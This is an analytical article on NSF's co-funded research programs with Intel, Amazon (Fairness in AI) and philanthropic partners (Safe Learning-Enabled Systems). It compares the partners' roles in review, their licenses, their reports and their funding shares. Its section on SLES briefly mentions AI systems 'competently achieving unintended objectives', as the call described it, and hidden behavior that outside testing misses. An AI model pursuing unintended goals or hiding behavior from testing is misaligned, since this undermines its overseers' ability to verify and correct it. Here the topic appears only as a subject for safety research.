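# The NSF–Amazon Fairness in AI Program as a Model for Co-Funded Federal Research

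## How NSF came to share research costs with companies and foundations

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds research in most fields of science and engineering, mainly at universities. From 2019 to 2022, it ran a grant program called the NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon (FAI). The grants funded research on how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to tell when systems do. NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million. Amazon builds and sells AI systems, so it was helping to pay for public research on a subject in which it had a commercial stake.

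NSF makes most of its grants through open competition. It publishes a solicitation that sets the subject, budget, review rules and conditions of award, and researchers submit proposals, which go through merit review. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a program officer on NSF's staff checks that a proposal is complete and typically sends it to outside experts. They rate it on intellectual merit, its potential to advance knowledge, and on broader impacts, its potential to benefit society. NSF can add other criteria for a particular program. The program officer weighs the experts' advice along with other factors, such as the mix of approaches across the program, and then, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process*, makes a recommendation to a division director. Staff judgment therefore matters a good deal even when no private partner is involved.

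In a staff memorandum of 1 December 2025, NSF (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two and allowed an NSF employee to write one of them when requests to outside reviewers don't produce enough reviews. NSF cited a reduced workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. The FAI program ran under the earlier three-review minimum.

In a co-funded program, NSF and at least one company or foundation share the cost of research under a single solicitation. When a company pays a university directly, it picks the researcher and settles the terms with the university, and no federal agency has a say. Amazon funds research both ways. In the first FAI solicitation, NSF pointed applicants to the Amazon Research Awards, the company's own grant scheme, as a separate source of money for fairness research.

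The joint route adds NSF's review and reputation. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, an article published shortly after the first awards, NSF called itself "a unique partner for industry" because researchers and the public had come to trust its standards.

### From research centers to joint calls

NSF's Industry/University Cooperative Research Centers, which bring companies and universities together, date from 1973, according to the National Academies' *National Science Foundation Industry/University Cooperative Research Centers Program*. NSF makes a small investment to start each center, and the center's members supply most of the money. The Engineering Research Centers followed in 1985, when American firms faced strong, government-backed foreign competitors. The ERC Association's *About the ERC Program* gives the original goal as 25 centers, each with companies as partners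 in research and teaching. In *Grant Opportunities for Academic Liaison with Industry* (August 1998), NSF described itself as a catalyst for such partnerships and wrote that industry could "outline new technical challenges" as well as help with support.

Under these schemes, the company typically joined a center or a project. Starting in 2014, the chip maker Intel joined NSF earlier, in the call for proposals, which carried both organizations' logos at the top.

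NSF (2014) posted the first of these calls at the end of May. It sought research on the security of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as cars, medical devices and utilities. NSF planned to fund two large projects at up to $1 million a year for three years and four small ones at up to $500,000 in total. Only the large projects carried Intel's name as well as NSF's. NSF and Intel also planned to host a five-day residential workshop before the deadline, where 20 to 30 researchers from different fields would develop ideas together.

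A partnership on visual computing followed in November of the same year. NSF (2014) wanted better ways to capture and interpret images, for uses such as augmented reality and machines that navigate buildings on their own. NSF and Intel intended to split the cost of every project equally, so Intel's share of the planned $6 million budget would be about $3 million.

Two more calls followed in 2016. In July, NSF (2016) sought new designs for wireless edge networks, the local networks that link devices such as robots, vehicles and sensors. These designs would organize a network around the information devices need, rather than around connections between particular machines, and for some uses would cut delays to about a thousandth of a second. *Update on the NSF-Intel partnership on ICN-WEN* (Srikanteswara, Foerster and colleagues, 2017) reported spending of $6.5 million over three years for three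 projects, slightly more than NSF and Intel had planned. In September, NSF (2016) sought software to automate much of the expert work of programming computers that combine several kinds of processor. Such computers were increasingly common, but few programmers knew how to make the best use of all their processors. NSF's 2018 call concerned microarchitecture, the internal organization of a processor, and how to complete more instructions in each clock cycle.

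| Call | Subject | Planned budget | Planned awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Security of cyber-physical systems | $8 million | 6 |
| November 2014 | Visual and experiential computing | $6 million | 6 |
| July 2016 | Wireless edge networks | $6 million | 2 to 3 |
| September 2016 | Programming tools for mixed hardware | $6 million | 2 to 3 |
| 2018 | Microarchitecture | $2.5 million | About 5 |

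Another partnership covered machine learning for wireless networks, and Intel (2020) announced its award recipients in June 2020. According to the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, the partnership sought learning methods that would let wireless systems share radio spectrum and work with limited resources, and ways to distribute machine learning computations reliably across devices at a network's edge.

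All of these subjects lie close to Intel's business. NSF justified the microarchitecture call partly in commercial terms, citing the yearly growth in performance "anticipated by the marketplace". Intel staff also had a visible part in running the programs. NSF listed an Intel Labs director among the contacts for the wireless edge call, and an Intel vice president and an Intel Fellow among those for the microarchitecture call. Intel's interest does not make the research less worthwhile. Faster processors and networks benefit many other people too, so the company and the public wanted broadly the same result.

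The practice spread to VMware, a software company that joined NSF in a 2016 call on computing security and a 2018 call on edge computing, and then to RINGS, a program on next-generation wireless networks with several technology companies. People brought the practice with them when they changed employers. When the Computing Community Consortium (2018) publicized the second VMware call, its vice chair, Mark Hill, said such partnerships could be a "win-win-win" for companies, researchers and the public. He noted that Chris Ramming had played a key part in arranging them at VMware and, before that, at Intel.

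### Amazon and fairness

The FAI program extended the joint call to a more sensitive subject. Natarajan, a vice president in the group behind Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, announced in *Amazon and NSF Collaborate to Accelerate Fairness in AI Research* that Amazon and NSF would each commit up to $10 million over three years. ETCentric's *Amazon, National Science Foundation to Further AI Fairness* reported the news on 27 March 2019. The total of up to $20 million was about 70% of the $28.5 million planned for all five Intel calls in the table.

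NSF issued three solicitations. The first, NSF 19-571, had a June 2019 deadline for full proposals. The second, NSF 20-566, closed on 13 July 2020. COSSA's *NSF Announces Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Amazon* listed that deadline for social scientists, whose fields the program also covered. The third, NSF 21-585, closed in August 2021. In the first round, NSF planned to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects of $750,000 to $1.25 million, each lasting up to three years. For the last round, NSF kept the $7.6 million but planned ten to twelve projects of $600,000 to $1 million, citing expected demand and available money. The $7.6 million is a little over a third of the $20 million ceiling, so it presumably covers both partners' contributions. NSF exceeded its plan for the last round, announcing thirteen awards worth up to $9.5 million in 2022. The program ended with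 that round.

Its stated topics included transparency, explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its answer), accountability, harmful bias and ways to reduce it, and methods for checking that a system is fair. NSF and Amazon also stated that they wanted AI systems that people would readily accept and organizations would deploy, and they expected the funded projects to "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Fairness and acceptance often go together, but they can conflict. For example, the program's wording allowed, but did not quite encourage, a study that might find a certain kind of system too biased to use, which would promote fairness but reduce acceptance of that system.

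Natarajan wrote that fairness in Amazon's machine learning systems was critical to customers' trust, and that the company needed to work with academic researchers to keep biases in data out of the systems it creates. He expected the research to produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications, which competitors could use as freely as Amazon. At the last round, Amazon Science quoted him on the need for "continued multi-sector investments" in trustworthy AI.

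NSF based its case on resources that companies have and universities lack. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, it mentioned datasets, computing capacity and in-house researchers who know how firms deploy AI. NSF argued that academics with access to such information could draw better conclusions about where systems go wrong, and that companies could apply the results sooner if the research questions started from real systems. This is a good argument for cooperation but a weaker one for sharing costs, since a company can fund half of a program without sharing its data, or share its data without funding anything.

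The agency also hoped to learn how to design later partnerships, and it described the program as "among the first of its kind". It had already issued calls with Intel for five years, and the same article mentions earlier collaborations with industry, but the subject was new. Research on bias in speech recognition or automated decisions might well embarrass Amazon or give regulators a reason to look at its products, while research on branch prediction is unlikely to embarrass a chip maker. The terms of the partnership therefore matter more here than they did for microarchitecture.

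### Philanthropic money and AI safety

Unlike a company, a foundation has no products to protect, though it may have firm views about which problems deserve attention. On 27 February 2023, NSF opened a program, later known as SLES, with two philanthropic partners, the Good Ventures Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In the program's solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024, on about nine awards a year. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over as long as three years. Synergy projects could receive up to $1.5 million over as long as four years and had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF would fund at most five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects at each deadline, for a total of $10 million a year if every award were for the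 maximum amount.

A learning-enabled system is one with machine learning components, such as a self-driving vehicle or a diagnostic tool. NSF wanted these systems to hold up under extreme events, and it wanted methods that detect strange or dangerous behavior while a system is in use. The ordinary practice of scoring a model on a fixed set of test cases reveals little about how it will behave in untested conditions. Researchers had to state precisely what "safe" meant for the whole system and what they were assuming about its surroundings, then support their safety claim with rigorous evidence, either from mathematical proof or from analysis and experiment.

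NSF counted crashes and wrong predictions as failures, along with less obvious faults. A system might report high confidence about inputs unlike anything in its training data. It might also end up "competently achieving unintended objectives", or pursuing goals its designers never meant to give it. NSF added that in some cases researchers would need to inspect a trained model's internal logic for behavior that outside testing would miss. Unintended objectives and the inspection of a model's internal logic are both central to AI safety, a field Open Philanthropy had supported for years.

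NSF excluded from the program work on defending systems against attackers and projects that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. Without the second exclusion, researchers could have sought funding for much ordinary machine learning work by calling it safety research.

### Co-funding in 2026

NSF's partnerships with industry have since expanded into training researchers. In 2026 the agency was not taking proposals for the cooperative research centers it had started in 1973, although it expected to issue a new solicitation later in the year. It also announced $47 million over five years to pilot a four-year PhD for more than 250 students, the first of whom were due to start that fall. The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership, a membership body for universities and companies, leads the pilot. A student's university pays for the first year and NSF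 pays for the remaining three, while a company provides matching money for at least a year of dissertation research at its own site.

Higher Ed Dive reported that companies were expected to contribute at least $100,000 per student over the four years. For 250 students that would be $25 million, or about a third of the combined spending by NSF and the companies. Amazon had pledged up to half of the funding for Fairness in AI. Yet the companies in the pilot are much more involved in the research than a sponsor that helps fund a grant program, because an industry mentor and an academic jointly advise each student, and some of the research takes place on company premises. NSF does specify in its award abstract that students stay enrolled at their universities and produce publishable research.

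While NSF was funding the pilot's design, Zhang reported for FYI, a science policy news service, that the agency had greatly reduced the number of awards in its existing graduate fellowship program. The cuts suggest that NSF may be less able to refuse a partner's terms than it was in 2019, though they don't show that it meant company money to make up for them.

Those terms differ from program to program far more than the budgets do. A partner that pays part of the bill might help write the call for proposals, sit in on project selection, send its own staff into the laboratory or get rights to use what the researchers invent, or it might get none of these things. The question for Amazon, Intel and Open Philanthropy is which powers and benefits each received for its share.

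## Who sets the subject and who chooses the projects

In the early partnerships, Intel had a large say in which projects won. For the 2016 program on wireless edge networks, NSF put each university team's proposal through merit review, and Intel's staff reviewed it separately. NSF wrote in the solicitation that Intel would consider whether a proposal might influence "the direction of Intel's long-range technology plans", as well as the wider industry's plans. The partners could share proposals and reviews with each other. A Joint Working Group of NSF and Intel staff would then recommend which proposals to fund.

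NSF did not state how the working group would settle a disagreement between the two reviews. Since both partners were to pay for every project, a proposal that Intel disliked probably had little chance. NSF kept the formal decision on its own grants, because an NSF program officer still had to make a recommendation to a division director. That step could prevent Intel from forcing through a weak project, but it was much less effective at preventing it from blocking a good one.

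The working group dated from the first partnership, on the security of cyber-physical systems. NSF (2014) gave Intel's members particular points to examine, such as whether a project's demonstrations would spur companies, including Intel, to act. Intel would also help NSF pick the mentors for the five-day workshop, who would comment on project ideas as researchers developed them. The mentors only advised, and NSF decided which teams to invite to submit full proposals. Applicants for the large projects had to explain how their leaders would regularly engage with an Intel program director or senior researcher. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked a collaboration plan.

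### Amazon and the foundations

Under the FAI rules, NSF ran the whole review, and Amazon could not take part in it, observe it or receive proposals. NSF would tell Amazon only how many proposals it had received, how many organizations had submitted them and how many proposals had received each rating. Once NSF had chosen the winners, it would give Amazon their names, email addresses, institutions and the amounts they had requested from NSF, so that Amazon could pay its share.

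Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington, who studies research funding, expected Amazon to gain insight into the researchers and institutions that applied, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a reprint of a 2019 *Seattle Times* story. The rules support his expectation only for the winners, because the count of organizations Amazon receives doesn't identify the other applicants.

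Amazon had one possible way to affect the outcome, by refusing to sign the separate agreement through which it paid each winner. Both partners intended to support every selected project, but NSF did not state what would happen if Amazon refused. This power was much weaker than Intel's, because Amazon could have used it only after NSF had made its choice, and without having received the proposal from NSF.

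In 2019, NSF set no limits on who could lead a project. By the 2021 round, it had restricted people who worked for Amazon, consulted for it or had an active agreement to provide services to it. They could take part only if their primary appointment was elsewhere and they acted strictly in that role. A professor who consulted for Amazon could still apply as a professor.

In the SLES program, NSF let Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures observe the review. They could read the proposals, the reviews without the reviewers' names, and summaries of the panels' discussions. NSF made the award decisions. The foundations' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by collaborating unpaid or writing a letter of support. The stricter rule makes sense because an organization that can read all the competing proposals shouldn't have its own staff on one of them.

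Observers can influence a panel without voting. A reviewer who hopes for a grant from a foundation may judge the approaches it favors more leniently while its staff are listening. Removing names from the written reviews protects reviewers less if the observers have heard them discuss the proposals.

### Intel's role in 2025

Intel still takes part in selection, but at a later stage and with less power. It is a funding partner in NSF's *Addressing Systems Challenges through Engineering Teams (ASCENT)*, whose 2025 competition was about combining many chips and other components in one large package. Intel staff could neither join nor observe the merit review. Afterward, NSF could show them the proposals it was considering for funding, along with unattributed reviews and panel summaries. NSF would consider Intel's views but make the final decision itself.

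Intel therefore could not add a proposal to NSF's shortlist, but it could help choose among the proposals on it. NSF planned six to nine awards, so Intel's advice on a few close calls could change a good part of the program. NSF also kept some distance between Intel and the applicants. Applicants could put trade secrets in a separate document that Intel would not see, and they could not include a letter of collaboration from the company. In 2014, by contrast, NSF had required applicants for large projects to plan for working with Intel.

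| Program | Could the partner read proposals? | Part in the review | Part in choosing awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF/Intel, 2016 | Yes | Ran its own internal review | Sat on the Joint Working Group that recommended awards |
| FAI (Amazon), 2019 and 2021 | No | None; received summary counts | None; received winners' names and budgets |
| SLES (Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures), 2023 | Yes | Observed; could read unattributed reviews and panel summaries | None; NSF decided |
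| ASCENT (Intel), 2025 | Only those under consideration for funding | None; could read unattributed reviews and panel summaries afterwards | Gave its views before NSF decided |

The foundations saw far more of the review than Amazon did. NSF did not say why in its solicitations, but an obvious possible reason is that proposals contain unpublished ideas that a company, unlike a foundation, could use in its products. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta told the *Seattle Times* that the agency had evaluated the Amazon program to ensure that it gave the company no competitive advantage.

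Some applicants might also have wanted to test Amazon's systems. Government Technology reported that Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had found Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, to be worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon disputed their methods and findings. Researchers planning a similar study would be unlikely to want Amazon to read their plan beforehand.

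Commercial advantage can't be the whole explanation, since NSF later let Intel read shortlisted proposals on chip packaging. How the money was paid may also matter. The foundations, and Intel in 2025, gave their share to NSF, while Amazon paid the winners itself. A funder that hands over its money may reasonably ask to see how NSF chooses to spend it. But this doesn't explain why Intel saw everything in 2016, when it paid universities directly. Open Philanthropy, which made its own grants in AI safety, may also have wanted to learn about the field from the proposals, including those that NSF turned down. Public criticism of Amazon is a poor explanation, because NSF excluded the company from the review in the first solicitation, before the critics responded to it.

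In VentureBeat's *Will Amazon’s cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*, Weber objected that Amazon was piggybacking on NSF's peer review and said it should "just give money to the National Science Foundation." The SLES foundations later did so, and they got more access to proposals than Amazon had. Giving the money to NSF would have removed Amazon's separate agreements with researchers, but NSF would still have needed a rule to keep Amazon out of the review.

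### Choosing the subject

Review rules apply only to the proposals researchers submit, and researchers write their proposals to fit the call. So a partner that gets the subject it wants can leave selection entirely to NSF and still receive research it finds useful.

Intel's calls were narrow. In the 2016 wireless call, NSF chose one design approach in advance and required every proposal to apply it to devices, to network infrastructure, and to security and privacy. NSF asked researchers to demonstrate the approach's "advantages and benefits" for devices, but also to discuss its disadvantages and compare it with other designs. For the 2025 competition, NSF announced the focus on large-scale chip packaging and Intel's arrival as a funding partner in the same list of revisions, and it referred applicants to an Intel web page for an example of such a system. Intel very likely had some influence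 on the subject, though this doesn't prove that Intel chose it.

The FAI call was much broader. NSF encouraged work on any application of AI and stated that its list of topics was incomplete. Researchers could propose methods for detecting bias in systems already in use, or try to prove that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other. A company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to ask for a proof that no system can be fair in every sense. NSF directed only one topic elsewhere. It thought differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without exposing any individual's data, was better suited to its security program.

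The requirements narrowed the field more than the topics did. NSF would return any proposal that lacked a section on fundamental research, one on putting the results into real systems through tests, pilots or deployment, or one on evaluation. Every project also had to show "computational innovation". NSF expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science in 2019, and required it by 2021. These conditions favored people who want to build or repair an AI system over people who ask whether a court or an employer should use one at all. But Amazon may not have asked for these conditions, since NSF's computing directorate was one of the two that ran the program.

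By 2021, NSF had expanded its list of topics to include social biases and participatory design, in which people who will use a system, or live with its effects, help to design it. It also named face recognition, speech and language as areas in need of new research, and Amazon had products in all of these areas. NSF acknowledged that different measures of fairness can lead to different conclusions, and that choosing among them takes more than technical knowledge. It wanted to hear from policy makers, business leaders, product developers and the justice system, among others. It did not list the people these systems are used to judge, though a participatory design project could have included them.

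NSF said the funded projects would achieve its aim of "broadened acceptance of AI systems", but acceptance was not among the criteria for rating proposals. Besides the usual two criteria, reviewers considered how well a proposal would pursue fundamental research that contributed to fairness, put innovations into real systems and spread the results, and evaluate progress. A study likely to embarrass the makers of an AI system could score well on all of these. The aim may have affected who applied more than how proposals were rated. A researcher who thought the public was already too accepting of some systems could easily have concluded that the program was not for them.

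NSF defined the subject more strictly in SLES. Besides excluding security research and ordinary gains in accuracy, it ruled out projects that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing safety, and projects on learning systems that did not focus on safety. Proposals had to describe the system's components, the reasons for the safety goals, a plan for establishing safety and a way to validate the results. Reviewers judged proposals on the same four points, so NSF's definition of the subject also shaped which projects were selected.

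NSF also wrote that SLES built on the "joint goals" of the agency and the two foundations, fairly openly acknowledging that the partners' aims mattered. Like the FAI call, the SLES call anticipated deployment. NSF would consider the program a success if developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems were safe to deploy. But the call asked for methods to establish *how far* a system was safe, and such methods can show that a system is unsafe. The FAI call would have been better with a similar aim, such as helping people judge which AI systems deserve acceptance.

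### Benkler's objection and NSF's reply

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who co-directed the university's Berkman Klein Center, made the best-known case against this kind of arrangement in a *Nature* commentary in May 2019. He accepted that companies had to contribute to the future of AI, but argued that they should not keep "the power they have gained to frame research" on their systems' effects on society (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019), or frame how society judges those effects morally. He wanted organizations that work on fair AI to have public funding, peer review and openness to civil society.

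AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* reported that Benkler also pointed to Facebook's investment in an AI ethics center at the Technical University of Munich and to Google's short-lived ethics board. He thought that growing distrust of large technology companies gave governments leverage, and that they should use it to make companies share data, under proper protection, with publicly funded researchers insulated from industry.

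In an emailed reply that AIwire published, NSF said that Amazon would play no part in selecting proposals and that the program would support fundamental research with open results. It said Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the project's leaders asked or agreed, and that the company did not seek information the project's researchers didn't intend to share widely. NSF added that many other companies and agencies considered fairness in AI a priority and stood to benefit. It also argued that partnerships bring pressing, real-world problems to university researchers.

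The solicitation supports what NSF wrote about selection and advice, but a rule on selection doesn't answer Benkler's complaint, which was that companies would frame the research by choosing its questions. NSF even concedes part of his case with its point about real-world problems, because a company that brings its problems to universities through a partnership influences which questions researchers ask. NSF later counted it as an advantage that research questions would start from real systems.

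The solicitation does not fully support Benkler's argument either. FAI had peer review, and public money was to cover half of its cost. A team could have used the grant to examine Amazon's products, and NSF would not have shown Amazon the proposal. NSF also had reasons for choosing the subject that were independent of Amazon. It cited a 2017 forum of the National Academies and the Royal Society and a 2018 workshop led by the Computing Community Consortium, where scientists had already treated fairness as a major research problem. Benkler's argument was stronger on data. He wanted governments to make companies share data with independent researchers, and the solicitation did not require Amazon to share any.

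Other critics overstated Amazon's power. NSF and Amazon left the definition of fairness open and invited researchers to propose and compare their own measures. But Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, listed the program among the industry's ties to academia, and Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research* summarized her description of it as a partnership "to define 'fairness.'"

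Weber raised a problem that review rules can't solve. He told the *Seattle Times* that researchers who refuse Amazon's money to avoid a conflict of interest might not apply, and so would lose access to a federal program designed for their field. They probably include some of the people best placed to study Amazon critically. They also had few alternatives. Bill Howe, a colleague of Weber's who welcomed the program, described it as the first devoted expressly to fairness in AI. NSF could have kept these researchers in the competition by letting winners decline Amazon's share and covering the difference itself.

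NSF did not state in the 2019 or 2021 solicitation who first proposed the program or who drafted the aim of broader acceptance. The wording could easily be NSF's own, because the agency's mission includes national prosperity and it often justifies research by its economic benefits. NSF could have answered Benkler much better by publishing what Amazon had asked it to put in the call and which requests it had refused.

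## How the money moves and what the private funder receives

Under the terms NSF published, researchers applying for an FAI award submitted one budget for the whole project, without dividing it between the two funders. NSF and Amazon then told the winners how they would split the cost and asked for revised budgets. NSF paid its share through an ordinary federal grant, and Amazon paid the rest under its own agreement with the university, which could be a contract or a gift. Each funder managed its agreement at its own discretion.

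A contract usually obliges a university to do something in return, while a gift usually doesn't. NSF did not state when Amazon would use each. Amazon could demand reports and a license to inventions, which seems more like a contract.

The procedure came from NSF's partnerships with Intel. In their 2016 wireless program, NSF had also asked applicants for a single budget, announced how the partners would split the funding, and left Intel to sign its own agreements. NSF said either partner could give a project extra money without the other having to match it.

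In the SLES program, researchers dealt only with NSF, and the foundations signed nothing with the universities. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave their money to NSF, which combined it with its own and made the awards as standard grants. The acknowledgment that NSF suggested for publications mentions "funds provided to the National Science Foundation" by the two partners.

### How much the private partners paid

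Amazon was to provide at most $10 million, half of the FAI total. Henry Kautz, who headed the NSF division in charge of the program, said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that each partner intended to provide about $10 million.

Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $5 million to NSF for SLES. Open Philanthropy typically recommended grants that Good Ventures then paid for, so the $5 million is probably the two partners' combined contribution, which would be a quarter of the planned $20 million. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, close to the $10 million it had planned for each of the program's two years. If all $5 million went into those awards, it covered 46% of the total.

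Amazon's payments are harder to find. NSF warned in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that the budgets in its list of funded projects include only NSF's share. To work out what Amazon paid, a reader has to find a project's total budget elsewhere and subtract NSF's share.

The foster-care project at the University at Buffalo is a convenient example. University at Buffalo's *UB receives $800,000 NSF/Amazon grant to improve AI fairness in foster care* (2020) gives the total in its title, and NSF's award data give the federal part as $468,631. So Amazon's part was:

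$800,000 − $468,631 = $331,369, or about 41% of the total.

The $800,000 figure appears to be rounded, since the researchers' funding page, University at Buffalo's *Building a Fair Recommender System for Foster Care Services*, lists $816,000. Amazon's share was nearly 43% if it paid the extra $16,000, or just under 41% if NSF added the money later.

Maryland Today's *Researchers Work to Make Artificial Intelligence Genuinely Fair* reported both funders' contributions to two projects from the last round. A University of Maryland project on graduate admissions received $625,000 from NSF and $375,000 from Amazon, while one on machine translation received $393,000 and $235,000. Amazon's share was about 37.5% in both cases.

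These two may well be typical of the round. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* lists an "award amount" for each winner, which for the Maryland projects is NSF's part alone. The amounts for eleven of the thirteen listed projects total $5.1 million, $4.4 million less than the $9.5 million Amazon announced for the round. The program limited each project to $1 million, so the other two could account for at most $2 million of the gap, and most of it must be Amazon's money. If Amazon paid 37.5% of the $9.5 million, its share was about $3.6 million.

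In the same list, five projects at five universities have NSF awards within a dollar of $392,993. The teams are unlikely to have arrived at that figure independently, so the funders probably settled on a standard sum and had the teams revise their budgets to fit it, rather than just dividing up what each team had asked for.

Three projects are too few to show that Amazon paid less than half of the whole program. Government Technology reported in 2019 that half of the first round's $7.6 million would come from Amazon, and the company may have paid more than half of some other projects. But the solicitations set no ratio, and all three known shares are below 50%. It is odd that the public has to use university press releases to work out Amazon's share of a program advertised as an equal partnership. Amazon does not credit its own funding in its list of winners.

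The SLES arrangement is easier to follow. NSF made each award in full, so the NSF grant is all the funding a project received under the program. The foundations' money was pooled with NSF's, so the private share of any one project can't be identified, but anyone can compare the foundations' grant with the program's total.

### Amazon's license and the rule on code

In return for its share of the funding, Amazon received rights to the results of the whole project, including the part that taxpayers paid for. University researchers could apply for patents only if they gave NSF and Amazon a license to any resulting inventions and written works, including software. The license was non-exclusive, so the university owned the patent and could license it to other companies. It was also worldwide, royalty-free and sub-licensable, so Amazon could use the invention anywhere without paying and pass that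 right on to others.

Margetta, the NSF spokesman, said that Amazon would have the same intellectual property rights as the federal government, Government Technology reported. The rights are worded the same way, but the comparison slightly understates Amazon's benefit. By law, the government ordinarily receives a royalty-free license to inventions made with its grants so that it can use them for public purposes, while Amazon could use them in anything it sold.

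The license also limited what a university could offer others. If an FAI team invented a better way to test speech recognition for bias and wanted to start a company, the university could not promise the company exclusive rights, because Amazon already had a license and could sub-license the invention to a competitor. This probably didn't matter much for most fairness research. A proof about conflicting definitions of fairness can't be patented, and a statistical method is often hard to patent.

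The rule on software affected many more projects. Researchers had to release all the code they wrote under BSD, Apache or an equivalent open-source license. These licenses let anyone use and change the code, including in a commercial product whose own code stays secret. NSF and Amazon ruled out every version of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to make its source code available on the same terms. They also excluded the less demanding Mozilla Public License.

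Researchers contributing to an established project that already used one of the excluded licenses could get an exception if both NSF and Amazon agreed. Researchers also needed approval from both to include third-party code that would restrict open distribution. Amazon could therefore veto some technical choices, although it could not veto the selection of proposals.

There is a decent case for the rule. Companies often avoid GPL code because they don't want to publish the software they combine it with, so they would be less likely to use a bias-detection tool released under the GPL, and the tool would reduce less bias. The rule also helped Amazon's competitors as much as Amazon. But it meant a company could take a publicly funded fairness tool, weaken its tests and sell the result without disclosing the changes. Some researchers would have wanted the GPL for that reason.

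The solicitation gave Amazon no right to approve or delay publications. NSF required researchers to publish all results, data and software promptly. They could delay only data and software that described an invention, to allow time for a patent application. Publications had to acknowledge both funders, so Amazon's name would appear alongside NSF's in fairness papers.

### Reports, visits and advice

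Amazon could require its own progress reports, in a format it chose, and could ask researchers to take part in calls, meetings and on-site reviews. NSF could join the calls and meetings. NSF would not give Amazon the reports that researchers wrote for NSF, and it would instruct researchers not to give Amazon anything confidential.

Regular meetings let a company follow a project much more quickly than waiting for its papers and get to know the people doing the work, though it isn't obvious what Amazon could learn from a site visit where its hosts could share only public information. The first solicitation required each team to send someone to two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, which Margetta said would be held at Amazon. Teams had to include the travel in their project budgets, so NSF was in effect helping to pay for researchers to visit its partner. By 2021, NSF had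 relaxed this to "up to two" meetings, with the second likely to be in Seattle and a virtual meeting possible.

Amazon's researchers could give advice on request, but it was not binding, and they were not to try to direct the research. Amazon could also host students as interns. Kautz told Nextgov that one benefit to students was that they might learn of job opportunities through Amazon's engagement. This also benefited Amazon, since few people had training in both machine learning and fairness.

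NSF changed the wording on Amazon's help between the first and last rounds:

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | Could be "involved with the projects as advisors" | Could "consult on the projects" |
| Software and computing | Amazon could provide software, computing infrastructure or other support | Amazon could refer teams to publicly available software, computing infrastructure or other support |
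| Information teams should keep from Amazon | Anything they did not intend to share "widely with other parties" | Anything they did not intend to share "publicly" |

Each change separated Amazon a little more from the projects. The last one closed a gap in the 2019 wording. A team might share data widely with hospitals or schools under confidentiality agreements without making it public, and under that wording it could arguably have shared the data with Amazon too.

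The change on software and computing is more awkward for NSF, which had cited companies' resources as a reason for the partnership. In 2019, NSF wrote that Amazon might supply prototypes and support related to its "internal research". By 2021, the offer was only that Amazon might point researchers to software they could have found themselves. Amazon may have provided more in practice, but a team planning its project in 2021 could count only on money, though it might also get some advice if it asked.

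### Intel's people and the foundations' reports

The FAI terms on patents and code closely match Intel's terms in the 2016 wireless program. Intel got the same kind of royalty-free license, and NSF excluded the same software licenses in nearly the same words, so Amazon's license wasn't a special favor. NSF seems to have started from a template designed for research on networks and chips and removed most of the terms that would have let the company take part in the work.

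The Amazon program removed many of the terms in Intel's partnership with NSF. Intel could place its own researchers on campus, part-time or full-time and at its own expense, if the university agreed. They would work alongside the academics and look for results that Intel or others could turn into products. Intel could also assign a senior researcher to help the lead academic oversee the project and manage some of its daily work. Its program director could join the project management team for Intel's part of the award. Intel could require reports and organize calls twice a year, and every project had to update a website monthly.

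This arrangement was often worthwhile for wireless networks, because an engineer who knows why a design would fail in a real device can save a university team a year of work. But NSF was right to drop it for FAI. In a study of whether a company's speech recognition fails people with certain accents, a resident employee of that company would be a serious problem, however helpful.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures asked much less of researchers than Amazon did. The SLES solicitation gives the foundations no patent license or private reports, and gives their staff no role in the projects. NSF would share information with them from the teams' annual and final reports, though it withheld such reports from Amazon. Every team already had to write these reports, so researchers had no extra paperwork.

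| Term | Intel, 2016 | Amazon, 2019 and 2021 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Own agreement with the university | Own agreement with the university | Through NSF |
| License to inventions | Royalty-free | Royalty-free | None |
| Code | Open source, no GPL | Open source, no GPL | No special rule |
| Reports | Could require its own | Could require its own | Information from NSF's reports |
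| Staff | Could work on campus and help manage projects | Advice on request | None |

One drawback of the lighter terms was that they gave the public a weaker guarantee of open-source code than the program with Amazon did. NSF required SLES teams to submit a plan for managing and sharing data, as it does in its other programs, but did not require them to release all their code as open source.

### Would it have been better to give NSF the money?

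Weber was right to worry about researchers who refused Amazon's money, because the solicitation offered no way to take the NSF grant without accepting Amazon's agreement. Government Technology quoted Sarah T. Roberts, who studies information at UCLA, as writing that she would love a share of the funding, but that there seemed to be a lot of foxes guarding the hen house.

Under the SLES design, researchers sign nothing with the private funder, owe it no license and answer only to NSF. This helps those who worry about obligations, such as a professor who might later criticize Open Philanthropy. The conflict of interest was also milder, since neither foundation sold AI systems.

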